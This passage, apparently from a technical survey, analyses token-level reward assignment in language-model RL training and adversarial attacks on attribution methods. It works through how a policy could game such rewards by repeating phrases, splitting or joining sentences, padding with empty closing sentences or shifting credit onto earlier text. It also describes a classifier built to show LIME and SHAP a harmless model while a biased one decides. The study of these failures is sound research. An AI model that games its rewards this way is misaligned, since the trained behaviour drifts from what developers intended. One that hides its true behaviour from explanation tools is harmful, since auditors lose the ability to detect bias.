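The rewards of earlier tokens are such a quantity. An algorithm can include them by giving every token the full score, or leave them out by giving each token its return. The average update is the same either way. Token rewards of this kind can therefore make training less noisy but can't change its average direction.

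He and colleagues conclude that a developer who has both token-level and response-level rewards can merge them into one score. They acknowledge that practice differs from theory because training uses a limited number of samples, and suggest that separate token rewards may help early on. They also propose an algorithm, TRePO, that samples several continuations from selected positions in a response and credits tokens with the change in the average score. This requires generating extra text.

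Attributions of a finished response don't meet the theorem's condition, because a later token can change the credit of an earlier one. Suppose a policy has written an opening and can choose between two endings. The table compares a complete attribution with RED for a request that scores 0 on its own.

| | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the whole response | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Attribution: credit to the opening | 0.8 | 0 |
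| Attribution: credit to the ending | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| RED: credit to the opening | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RED: credit to the ending | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ending A is better and has the higher total under the attribution. But 0.8 of A's reward goes to the opening, which the policy has already written when it chooses the ending. The return from that point is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, so training favours B. Mixing in some of the final score may not be enough to fix this. With α at 0.8, SCAR's setting for two of its three tasks, the returns would be 0.36 for A and 0.9 for B. RED subtracts the same 0.5 from both endings, so A stays ahead.

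Cao and colleagues' theorem remains true, since A still belongs to the policy with the highest expected total. Their proof doesn't show that PPO will find that policy. Giving every token the full total would remove the problem, but the total equals the score, so the method would become ordinary sequence-level training again. How much the problem matters depends on how far later text can change earlier tokens' credit in real reward models.

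### Discounts, lengths and baselines

The equal-total argument assumes that γ is 1. If γ is lower, two responses with the same score can have different returns, and a policy gains by getting its credit earlier. With γ at 0.95, a unit of credit on the last token of a ten-token response is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.63, of a unit on the first. In a 200-token response, it is worth about 0.00004. Cao and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their experiments, and the proofs for ABC and for Koo and colleagues' method also assume that γ is 1.

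Potential-based shaping accounts for discounting by including γ in F. RED's formula leaves γ out, so it matches this form exactly only when γ is 1. When γ is lower, each new token before the last receives an extra reward of (1 − γ) times the score of the text so far. If γ is 0.95 and the prefix scores 4, the extra reward is 0.2 per token, a small incentive to keep writing while the score is high.

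The parameter λ in PPO's advantage estimates has a similar effect. He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as its typical range. With λ at 0.95 and γ at 1, a token's advantage estimate directly includes 0.63 of a reward that arrives nine tokens later. The rest comes through the network that estimates V, so when that network is inaccurate, the position of the credit matters even without discounting.

Some token rewards have totals that grow with length. P2T gives every token the full step score plus a bonus. If a developer summed these rewards, with η at its default of 0.5, a step that scored 0.8 would receive 8.4 at 10 tokens and 16.4 at 20. The policy could nearly double its reward by saying the same thing in twice as many tokens. For a step with a negative score, the policy would do better to use fewer tokens.

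Baselines can have the same effect less visibly. Integrated Gradients attributions, for example, add up to the response's score minus a baseline's score, and for text the baseline may be a row of null tokens as long as the response. Suppose the reward model gives −1 to 50 null tokens and −3 to 100. If a 50-token response and a 100-token response both score 2, their attributions add up to 3 and 5, so the longer one gets more reward despite the equal scores. SCAR avoids this by setting the score of a blank response to 0 instead of measuring it. RED avoids it by using the request alone as the baseline, so the baseline score doesn't change with the length of the response.

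P2T adds its token rewards directly to the advantage, so they don't accumulate with length, but the equal-total argument doesn't apply to them either. Using an immediate reward as an advantage is the same as computing a return with γ = 0, so only the ordinary GRPO part of the advantage reflects whether the final answer was right. When the process reward model is less reliable, Wu and colleagues recommend giving the token rewards a smaller weight or increasing their weight gradually.

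### Step rewards that change which answers rank highest

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, measured how often added step rewards change which responses have the highest total reward. They used the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 responses to 5,750 questions. Each response has a chain of reasoning and a final answer. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor, and a correct final answer earns 1.

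Adding these rewards together favours long reasoning that looks sound. A wrong answer with six good lines gets 6, while a right answer with three good lines gets 4. For each question, Forbes and colleagues found the response with the highest total and compared the others with it. A false negative is a right answer that scores below the highest total, and a false positive is a wrong answer that reaches it. The table gives each as a share of all responses.

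| Reward | Right, at the top | Right, below the top (false negative) | Wrong, at the top (false positive) | Wrong, below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step rewards | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta, an earlier correction | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The false negatives may be less serious than they look. Without step rewards, all the right answers to a question tie at 1, so any step reward that breaks the tie produces false negatives, even if another right answer scores highest. The false positives are fewer but more serious. With the original rewards, they make up about 30% of the top-scoring responses.

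Forbes and colleagues adapted two corrections to language models, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS). GRM subtracts the response's average step reward from each step, so labels of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The adjusted rewards always sum to zero, so only the final answer affects the total. ADOPS adjusts rewards only where the ranking of answers would otherwise change. It lowers the reward of a wrong answer just enough to keep it below a right one, and raises the reward of a right answer that would otherwise not rank highest.

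Forbes and colleagues analysed an existing dataset and did not train a policy. GRM's zeros follow from its arithmetic, because a total that contains only the final reward must rank the right answers highest. They don't show what a policy would learn from the individual step rewards, which depend on later steps through the average. Suppose a policy is choosing the fourth and last line of a response whose first three lines are good. A line with a good label that leads to a wrong answer has a return of 0. A line with a poor label that leads to the right answer has a return of −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. An algorithm that uses returns would favour the wrong answer at that point, even though the complete response totals 0 with the wrong answer and 1 with the right one.

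## How text can move credit between tokens

Two responses can earn the same total reward but have very different token rewards. Repeating a phrase, or using a full stop instead of a semicolon, can change which tokens training reinforces even if the reward model's score stays the same. Ordinary wording choices can cause this without any search for adversarial edits.

How reward is split among tokens matters because training rarely finds the best policy. Training makes small updates from a limited number of samples and can settle at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Chan and colleagues gave every method the same total reward per response, but on film reviews ABC still reached sequence-level training's highest average score in fewer than half as many steps, and then exceeded it. Koo and colleagues note that changing the split doesn't guarantee a better local optimum. A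 split that misplaces credit can also reinforce habits that lower the score.

### Lost signs

P2T ignores the sign of a token's influence. Suppose a step scores 0.8 and contains three tokens, and η is 0.5. The last column shows the signed version that Wu and colleagues also tried, which subtracts the bonus when the influence is negative.

| Influence on the step's score | Share of total influence | P2T reward | Signed version |
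|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.4 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| +0.1 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under P2T, the harmful token gets a higher reward than the mildly helpful one. In a step that scores −0.8, the same influences give rewards of −1.00, −0.96 and −0.84, so the token that raised the score most gets the largest penalty.

However, the policy chooses among alternative tokens at each position, not among these three tokens. Replacing the harmful token with a neutral one would raise the step's score to 1.2, and the neutral token would receive 1.2, compared with 0.96 for the harmful token. P2T therefore still discourages the harmful token, but the gap is 0.24 instead of the 0.4 that the step scores alone would give.

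The order reverses when the harm is small. If all three influences were ten times smaller, the rewards in the table would not change, because P2T uses only each token's share. But a neutral token would raise the step's score only to 0.84 and would earn 0.84, less than the harmful token's 0.96, so training would favour the harmful token. A habit is therefore most likely to escape a penalty when it is only slightly harmful and no other token in the step has much influence.

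Wu and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by pointing out that the signed version did worse in training. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, policies trained with it solved 52.6% of problems on average, against 53.8% for the standard version and 50.6% for step scores without any split. But the signed version also changes the sum of the bonuses. The standard bonuses in this step always add up to 0.4, whereas the signed ones add up to 0.08 here and could add up to anything between −0.4 and 0.4 in other steps with the same score. This is the imbalance that Wu and colleagues suspect. They give only one figure for each version, so part of the 1.2-point gap may be chance.

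Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attention has the same weakness. They argue that the damage is limited because a mixed response scores closer to zero, which makes all its token rewards small. But a response can contain a harmful phrase and still score well above zero. Suppose a review would score 2, with half the attention on its opening. Once the policy has written the opening, its remaining return is 1. It could then add a phrase that lowers the score to 1.6 but draws 40% of the attention. The opening's share falls from 50% to 30%, so the remaining return rises to 70% of 1.6, or 1.12, and training favours the phrase even though it makes the review worse.

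Assigning part of the score at the end helps, but only if that part is large enough. If ABC distributes 80% of the score through attention, a weight that Koo and colleagues adopt from Chan and colleagues, the remaining return is still higher with the phrase (1.216) than without it (1.2). Signed credit ranks the two correctly. If the opening and the rest each contribute 1 and the phrase contributes −0.4, the remaining return is 0.6 with the phrase and 1 without it. These figures follow from the formulas, and neither team tested such a case in training.

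### Repetition

Suppose a step scores −0.8 because it contains an arithmetic error, and replacing the error with a neutral token would bring the score to 0. Two other tokens have an influence of 0.1 each. If the policy states the error twice, replacing either copy alone leaves the score unchanged, so both copies have an influence of zero. The table gives the P2T rewards for these exact influences.

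| | Error appears once | Error appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy of the error | −1.12 | −0.80 |
| Each of the other two tokens | −0.84 | −1.00 |

Repeating the error moves the extra penalty to tokens unrelated to the error. The copies still get −0.80 because every token in the step gets the step's score.

P2T estimates influence from gradients instead of removing tokens, so its estimate for a real network may not be exactly zero. Wu and colleagues did not test repeated errors. Other work has measured the effect with actual removal. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives every agent in a team of language models an identical clone, and the credit from removing one agent at a time falls to zero. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) covers facts in long documents with gray boxes and checks whether a model's answer changes. The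 answer can stay the same when the document states the fact elsewhere.

That study also tested ContextCite, a method similar to LIME. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, which together received about as much as a fact that appeared only once. Shapley values also split the credit. For example, if an error appears twice and lowers the score by two points in total, each copy gets −1.

Splitting works well for errors, because a policy that has already made an error lowers its remaining return by 1 if it repeats the error. But splitting also rewards repeating good phrases. If a phrase adds two points to the score and the policy writes it twice, each copy gets 1. After the first copy, repeating the phrase raises the remaining return by 1, even though it doesn't change the score.

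Repeating a phrase can also increase its combined credit at the expense of other text. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study games with diminishing returns, in which a player adds less when more of the others are already present. They prove that a player who enters such a game twice never gets a lower Shapley total than by entering once, if the second copy adds nothing to the score.

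In their example, a player adds 3 on its own, an average of 2 when one of the other two players is present, and 1 when both are. In a response, the player would be a phrase and the other players would be the rest of the text. The table gives the combined credit of all copies of the player. It includes the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contribution over every subset of the other players, weighting each subset equally.

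| Copies of the phrase | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Removing one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

In each order of arrival, the first copy gets the credit. With more copies, the first tends to arrive earlier, when the phrase still adds a lot, so the copies' combined credit approaches 3, the phrase's value alone. Since the score hasn't changed, the other phrases lose the credit that the copies gain. The Banzhaf value doesn't reward copying in this example, but it generally isn't complete, so a method that used it would no longer keep the total credit across all phrases fixed.

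These results assume that the extra copy doesn't change the score. A reward model that penalizes repetition would lower the score of the whole response, which could outweigh the shift in credit. The incentive to add a copy is strongest where the copy barely affects the score, for instance because the policy has paraphrased it.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) measured the equivalent effect in payments for training data. On synthetic classification tasks, contributors who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under false names raised their Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount. Burnat and Davidson chose these manipulations deliberately, so the figure shows how large the effect can be but not how often a policy would find such manipulations.

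### Where one unit ends and the next begins

When Cao and colleagues use phrases or sentences as units, programs find the boundaries from the text's grammar and punctuation. The policy writes the text, so it has some control over how many units the text contains.

Suppose a response earns one point only if it contains both a claim and the evidence for it. If each takes one sentence, each sentence gets ½ of the credit. If the evidence is split across two sentences and the reward model requires both, each of the three sentences gets ⅓, so the evidence gets ⅔ in total. If the claim comes first, the return after it therefore rises from ½ to ⅔, so training favours splitting the evidence.

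Burnat and Davidson use the same arithmetic for data contributors. If a score requires all n units, splitting one into k required units raises its combined share from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In a response with ten necessary sentences, splitting one into ten necessary pieces would raise its share from 10% to 53%. They prove that no payment rule can both give every submitted unit its exact Shapley value and prevent gains from splitting. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) covers the "shell company" attack, a related manipulation of data groups.

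Joining units can also increase their combined credit. Suppose the reward model gives one point to a response with at least two of three reasons. If all three appear as separate sentences, each gets ⅓. If a semicolon joins two of them, the joined sentence is enough for the point and the third reason adds nothing, so the joined sentence gets 1 instead of the ⅔ its two parts got separately.

*Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) studies networks whose links share a payment for the flow they carry. In one example, splitting a link raises its payment from 1/30 to 2/42. In another, merging two links raises their combined payment from 2/6 to 1/2. Shapley rewards therefore have no general bias towards short or long sentences. The direction of any bias depends on whether the reward model requires the pieces together or treats them as substitutes.

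These gains have limits in weighted voting games, where a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) derives upper and lower bounds on how far a player can change its power by dividing its votes among several identities. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) proves that splitting cannot raise the large players' combined power, measured by the Shapley value applied to voting, above twice their share of the votes. This bound doesn't apply to a reward model because sentences don't have a fixed number of votes.

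Regrouping can greatly change attributions for language models too. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) computes Shapley values for the words in prompts that ask a model to choose between flights. With the original grouping, prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit. When all the other words in the same prompts formed a single unit, this rose to 64.7%, partly because positive and negative contributions cancelled within that unit.

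Tabular data gives similar results. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) found that the way a dataset encodes its features affects their SHAP values. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that binning a numerical feature such as age changed between 0.8% and 5.8% of predictions, but materially changed the SHAP attributions in a large majority of cases. An attribution can therefore change a lot while the output it explains stays almost the same.

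It is less clear how much this matters in training. Cao and colleagues compared tokens and phrases as units on the summarisation task, with only one run of each, and the two runs reached similar rewards. They did not check whether the policies changed their punctuation. The researchers also chose the units themselves, whereas a policy would have to discover from its own samples that a full stop in a certain place brings more reward.

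### Credit on full stops and last tokens

In Cao and colleagues' film review, ABC put much of the credit on the final full stop. Koo and colleagues saw something similar with other attribution methods. In one of their tasks, the policy picks two of three sentences to continue a story. They coloured the tokens of one response by reward and found that almost all of their methods still favoured the last token. They suspect this happens because the reward model learned to produce its score at that token.

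Part of the cause may be w₂, the fraction of the score that the formula always assigns to the last token. The rewards were more uniform when the search set w₂ to zero for a combination of SHAP, LIME and attention.

Credit on the last token does little harm if the algorithm uses returns, because every earlier token's return includes that credit. If the last token gets all the credit, the method becomes ordinary sequence-level training and loses the intended benefit of splitting the reward across tokens. But P2T adds each token's reward directly to that token's own advantage, so credit on a full stop reinforces only that token.

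Credit that goes to the end of every sentence is more of a problem, because the policy can write more sentences. Suppose a response scores 2 and ABC divides the credit equally among its four sentences. After the fourth, no return remains. If the policy adds "I hope this helps" and the new sentence draws a fifth of the attention, that sentence earns 0.4 even if the score is still 2. Training would favour the extra sentence, and the four useful sentences would earn less.

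If the response instead scores −2, the extra sentence receives −0.4 and training favours stopping. Because a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary, subtracting a constant from every score could turn a reward for padding into a penalty. Sequence-level training with a group average avoids this problem because the constant cancels. The same reasoning applies to Koo and colleagues' softmax.

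Published comparisons give little evidence about such padding. Cao and colleagues limited film reviews to 16 to 24 tokens and set the length of summaries at 53 tokens. Only their instruction-following task allowed longer responses, up to 256 tokens, and they used sentences as units for longer text. They report rewards and judges' preferences for these tasks, but not how often the policies added empty closing sentences.

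### The choice of null token

A developer picks the null token before training, and that choice also moves credit. In P2T, switching from a null token with embedding e₀ to one with embedding e₀′ changes the estimate of a token's influence by

∇R(eᵢ) · (e₀ − e₀′)

The gradient differs between tokens, so the change does too. Some tokens gain influence and others lose it, even though the text and its score stay the same.

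Wu and colleagues trained policies with four null tokens and measured the average share of problems solved on the seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Null token | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a turn in a conversation | 50.3% |
| None (step scores without a split) | 50.6% |

With the end-of-turn token, the split brought no benefit. Wu and colleagues think this is because the process reward model judges whether a response is complete, and the token is evidence about that. Replacing a word with it therefore adds information instead of removing it. The zero vector and the average embedding don't signal the end of a turn, but the reward model never saw them in training, so its gradients may be a less reliable guide to how they would affect the score.

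The size of the bonus mattered much less than which tokens received it. The result varied by at most 0.6 points as η went from 0.25 to 1, compared with 3.5 points between the best and worst null tokens. These are the clearest training results on moving credit within a step, because the policy, the reward model and the step scores all came from the same set-up. As with the signed version, there is one figure per setting, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

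*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* provides contrary evidence. Its flight experiment replaced absent words with an underscore, an empty string or random tokens, and also tried other scales for the model's output. The median credit for prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. The median combines several words across sixteen prompts, so larger changes in the credit for individual words could cancel out. The experiment also scored the altered prompts directly, whereas P2T uses a linear estimate, which can be inaccurate even if the reward model would have scored the altered text sensibly.

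## How small edits to a text change its attributions

The shifts in credit described so far follow from formulas and small imaginary reward models. Research on adversarial attacks has measured similar shifts in real networks. An attacker turns an input x into x′ so that the network's output barely moves but its attributions do. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, express the aim as two conditions:

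f(x′) ≈ f(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

where f is the network's output and h is the attribution. Other attacks alter the network's weights, but a policy trained against a frozen reward model can change only the text.

### Attacks on images

Researchers first demonstrated these attacks on image classifiers. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a change δ that would

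maximise D(h(x), h(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and the same predicted label

Here D measures how far two attributions differ, and the algorithm follows the gradient of D for 300 small steps. On 512 images, the attacks drastically rearranged the attributions from three gradient-based methods without much effect on the network's confidence. In one case, the credit moved from a lorry to a cloud above it. Even when Ghorbani and colleagues only added random noise, shifting every pixel up or down by 8 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The attacks were far more effective than noise. Integrated Gradients was the most robust to them, but P2T, *Grad2Reward* and DATC all use a single gradient instead.

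An attacker can also choose the new attribution in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, picked a target attribution hᵗ and minimised

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + c ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the attribution towards the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and c sets the balance between them. The attack covered 100 images for each of six attribution methods, and could give a picture of a dog the attribution of a cat. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001.

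### Kinks and curvature

Both teams trace the effect to the shape of the function a network computes. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so no edit can change the gradient. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within small regions, but its gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between them.

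A toy score shows what happens at a boundary. A response gives two reasons, and its score is the strength of the better one, f = max(x₁, x₂). The strengths are 1.00 and 0.99, and a slight rewording swaps them. The score stays at 1.00, but the credit may not stay put:

| Method | Credit before (first, second) | Credit after (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
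| Removing one reason at a time | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| Shapley values, starting from zero | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The two gradient methods transfer all the credit, while the Shapley values change by 0.01. If a rewording changes the score of each masked text by at most ε, a Shapley value can change by at most 2ε, because it is an average of differences between two such scores. This protection is partial, because an edit can change the scores of the masked texts without changing the score of the complete text.

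Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the gradient's direction can change. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface's greatest curvature is λ, moving a distance d along it changes the gradient's direction by at most |λ|d. Two inputs that are close in a straight line can be far apart along a strongly curved surface, so their gradients can differ a lot. In a network with smoothed ReLU units, |λ| is at most βC, where β sets how sharply each unit bends and C depends on the weights. Defences that smooth the attribution rely on this result.

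An image attack can spread its change over thousands of pixels in tiny steps, but a text attack has to replace whole words or tokens, and each replacement is a large jump from one embedding to another. The bound is too loose to be much use for jumps that large, so the evidence has to come from experiments on text.

### Replacing words

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked Integrated Gradients and LIME on text classifiers. Their algorithm starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, and keeps the version whose attribution differs most from the original. The new word must be the same part of speech, the sentence must keep roughly the same meaning by an automatic measure, and the predicted label must not change.

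The table gives the average rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients attributions before and after the edits, on sentences from film reviews. A correlation of 1 means the words keep their order of importance, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues also chose among the candidate sentences at random.

| Classifier | Under 10% of words replaced: searched | Under 10%: random | 40–50% replaced: searched | 40–50%: random |
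|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT-adv | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

With few replacements, random choice accounts for more than half of the drop from 1. The search adds another 0.15 to 0.20 to the drop. BERT-adv had extra training to resist attacks on its predictions, yet its attributions were the least stable of the three. Making a reward model's score more resistant to attack therefore doesn't necessarily make its attributions more stable.

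Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar search on six kinds of network and included attention among the attributions they tested. In one film review, they replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage", and the correlation between the Integrated Gradients attributions before and after the edit fell to 0.18. Attention in transformers was generally harder to change than the other attributions, but when they attacked BERT's attention heads one at a time, heads in the later layers tended to be less stable. They tested heads separately because they expected the effects to average out across all 144. ABC uses the last layer but averages over its heads, so its average may be steadier than any single head.

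Synonym lists often produce odd sentences, so Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, took replacements from a language model that fills in masked words. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" brought the correlation down to −0.05. They rate an attack by the change in attribution divided by the change in the text, so an edit scores highly if it moves a lot of credit and readers would barely notice it. When they measured text change by meaning, their attack typically scored 30% to 50% higher than the synonym search.

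All of these attacks target classifiers rather than reward models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests a language model, Phi-3 medium, by comparing the attributions of sentences in the active and passive voice. It finds its own method more stable than the alternatives, but it does not search for damaging edits.

### How much of the change is real

LIME masks words at random, so its attributions can change even when the text doesn't. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation before attacking LIME. They criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 masked samples per text, which makes LIME look less stable than it is, and for replacing the most important words, which would change any reasonable attribution. Their own attack uses 1,500 to 4,500 samples and does not replace the top-ranked words. It may replace 10% of a text's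 words, or three words if the text is short. The table shows the share of DistilBERT's top-ranked words that stayed at the top.

| Texts (average length) | Words counted | No edit | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (230 tokens) | Top 5 | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| Descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens) | Top 3 | 88% | 85% | 73% |
| Sentences labelled for gender (11 tokens) | Top 2 | 89% | 72% | 71% |

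On film reviews, an average of about 4.2 of the top five words stayed in the top five with no edit and about 3.8 after the search, so the attack displaced an extra 0.4 of a word per review. On the shortest texts, random edits changed the attributions almost as much as the search did, probably because three replacements alter a large part of an 11-token sentence. Some individual shifts were much larger than the average. In one description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh.

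The choice of similarity measure can also exaggerate the change. In an example from *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024), "vomit" ranks third with a LIME weight of 0.35 before the edit, and "puked" ranks third with 0.34 after it. A measure that matches words by spelling counts this as one word lost and another gained, but a token reward at that position would hardly change.

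Rank correlation can also mislead because it ignores the amount of credit. In a text of ten tokens, one might have 91% of the credit and the other nine between 0.9% and 1.1% each. Reversing the ranking of those nine would move only half a percent of the credit, but the rank correlation would fall to −0.45. We therefore can't tell from the published correlations how much reward would have moved.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that when gradients differ between two inputs, the network itself is fragile and the attribution method is not to blame, because a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input. Edits do change what happens inside language models. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how typos, altered words and scrambled word order affect the outputs and internal representations of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. In GPT-2, substitutions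 chosen with gradients disrupted both more than the same number of random ones. The study did not measure attributions, so its results can't show how much of a change in attribution accurately reflects a change in the model.

This objection matters more for explanations than for rewards. Someone debugging a network wants to know if its computation has changed. A developer who trains on token rewards needs the credit to go to the tokens that made the response good, and attributions can fail to do this even when they accurately reflect a fragile computation.

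The largest gap in the evidence for reward models is that the text attacks preserve a classifier's label, whereas a reward model returns a score. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, three replacements turn "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still labels it negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), it falls from 3.9 to 0.3. Even the "delete key" edit, which lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95, lowered the log-odds by 1.7. Under the usual formula for reward models, if two texts' scores differ by that much, people should prefer the higher-scoring one about 84% of the time.

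The RoBERTa results are better evidence that attributions can change without the score changing. The model's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four replacements, although rounding could hide some change. The image attacks are even stronger evidence, because Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the raw scores behind the class probabilities nearly constant in further tests.

### What a policy could find by sampling

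These attackers search for the largest change in attribution on one input at a time, and the image attackers use gradients to find it. A policy does neither, and can exploit an unstable attribution only by learning a pattern that increases reward across many responses.

A policy would also rarely try many of these edits, and training can't reinforce a wording that the policy never samples. Burger and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the words in film reviews, which roughly doubled the reviews' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, from 33 to 67. Doubling perplexity halves the average probability per token, so each replacement made the whole text about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, times less likely. The replacements that a language model proposed, such as "hit" for "press", are much closer to what a policy would write.

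The closest published analogue to a learned habit is an experiment by Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues. They attacked half of their test texts, listed the most common replacement for each word, and applied the list to the other half without consulting any model. On film reviews, the list turned "good" into "decent" and "great" into "whopping". These fixed substitutions still lowered the correlation between old and new attributions, so some of the sensitivity comes from common words rather than particular texts. But the original search looked for any change in attributions, while a policy benefits only from changes that raise its rewards on average.

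A policy could learn to exploit even a small average gain. Suppose one of two equally good wordings raises a token's return by 0.02 on average, and returns vary between samples with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 5,625 samples, the standard error is 0.5/√5,625, or about 0.007, which is a third of the gain. If the choice comes up once in every response, 88 groups of 64 responses provide that many samples. Over a long training run, a slight but consistent bias towards a common word is therefore easier to exploit than a large shift that occurs in only one text.

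### When moved credit pays

If a wording gains credit in some responses and loses as much in others, the effects cancel on average. Instability alone therefore makes training noisier without benefiting the policy.

A consistent shift matters if it changes the quantity the algorithm uses. In this example, the policy is midway through a response and can choose among four options for the next word. The finished response scores 2 whichever it chooses.

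| Wording | Credit to earlier text | Credit to this word | Credit to later text | Return at this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An algorithm that uses returns favours B, because B takes credit away from text that the policy has already written. It treats A and C alike and discourages D. B can take more credit late in a response, where there is more earlier text to take it from, and none at the first token. A method that adds each token's own credit to its advantage, as P2T does, would favour C instead. Sequence-level training does not favour any of the four.

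DATC reweights the advantage without changing the reward, but a similar bias can still arise because its weights depend on the sign of the advantage. A word that the reward model's gradient favours gets a high weight in good responses and a low one in bad responses. With weights of 2 and ½, it gains 2 from a response with an advantage of 1 and loses only ½ from one with an advantage of −1. If the word appeared equally often in good and bad responses, a constant weight would make its gains and losses cancel. With DATC's weights, training makes the word more likely even if it has no effect on the final score.

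When γ is 1, RED gives a policy no incentive to choose a wording that changes only the attributions and not the final score. The return at a word is the final score minus the score of the text before it, so a wording that doesn't change the final score can't change the return.

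## Attributions computed by a network that training can change

When the reward model is frozen, a policy can change the attributions only by writing different text. If training also changes the network that computes the attributions, the same text can get different attributions after an update. Two networks can give the same output for every text a policy would write and still produce very different attributions, because attribution methods use more than those outputs. Gradients depend on how the output changes as embeddings shift to values that match no token, removal methods depend on scores for masked texts, and attention weights depend on how information moves through the network.

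### Models built to mislead

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to hide a biased classifier from regulators. The altered inputs that LIME and SHAP score tend not to resemble real data, so a second classifier can learn to recognise them. The company can then deploy

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f is the biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get the decisions of f, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure ψ.

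One test used COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased classifier predicted high risk from race alone, and the harmless one used one or two invented features unrelated to race. With one invented feature, LIME ranked that feature first for every defendant in the test set. In one case, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature's went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants with one invented feature and for 67% with two. The classifier built to fool SHAP also matched the biased classifier's predictions on only 91% of the test set, compared with 100% for the one built to fool LIME.

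Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two invented features to completeness. Suppose f gives a defendant a score of 1, and ψ gives 0 to every altered version. If the defendant's features are restored one at a time, the score rises only when the last one is restored. With ten features, each is last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.1. Race gets no more credit than any other feature, but its credit can't all be moved to one invented feature.

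Gradients don't depend on altered inputs, but a trainer can change them directly. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three image classifiers to minimise

L_C + λ L_F

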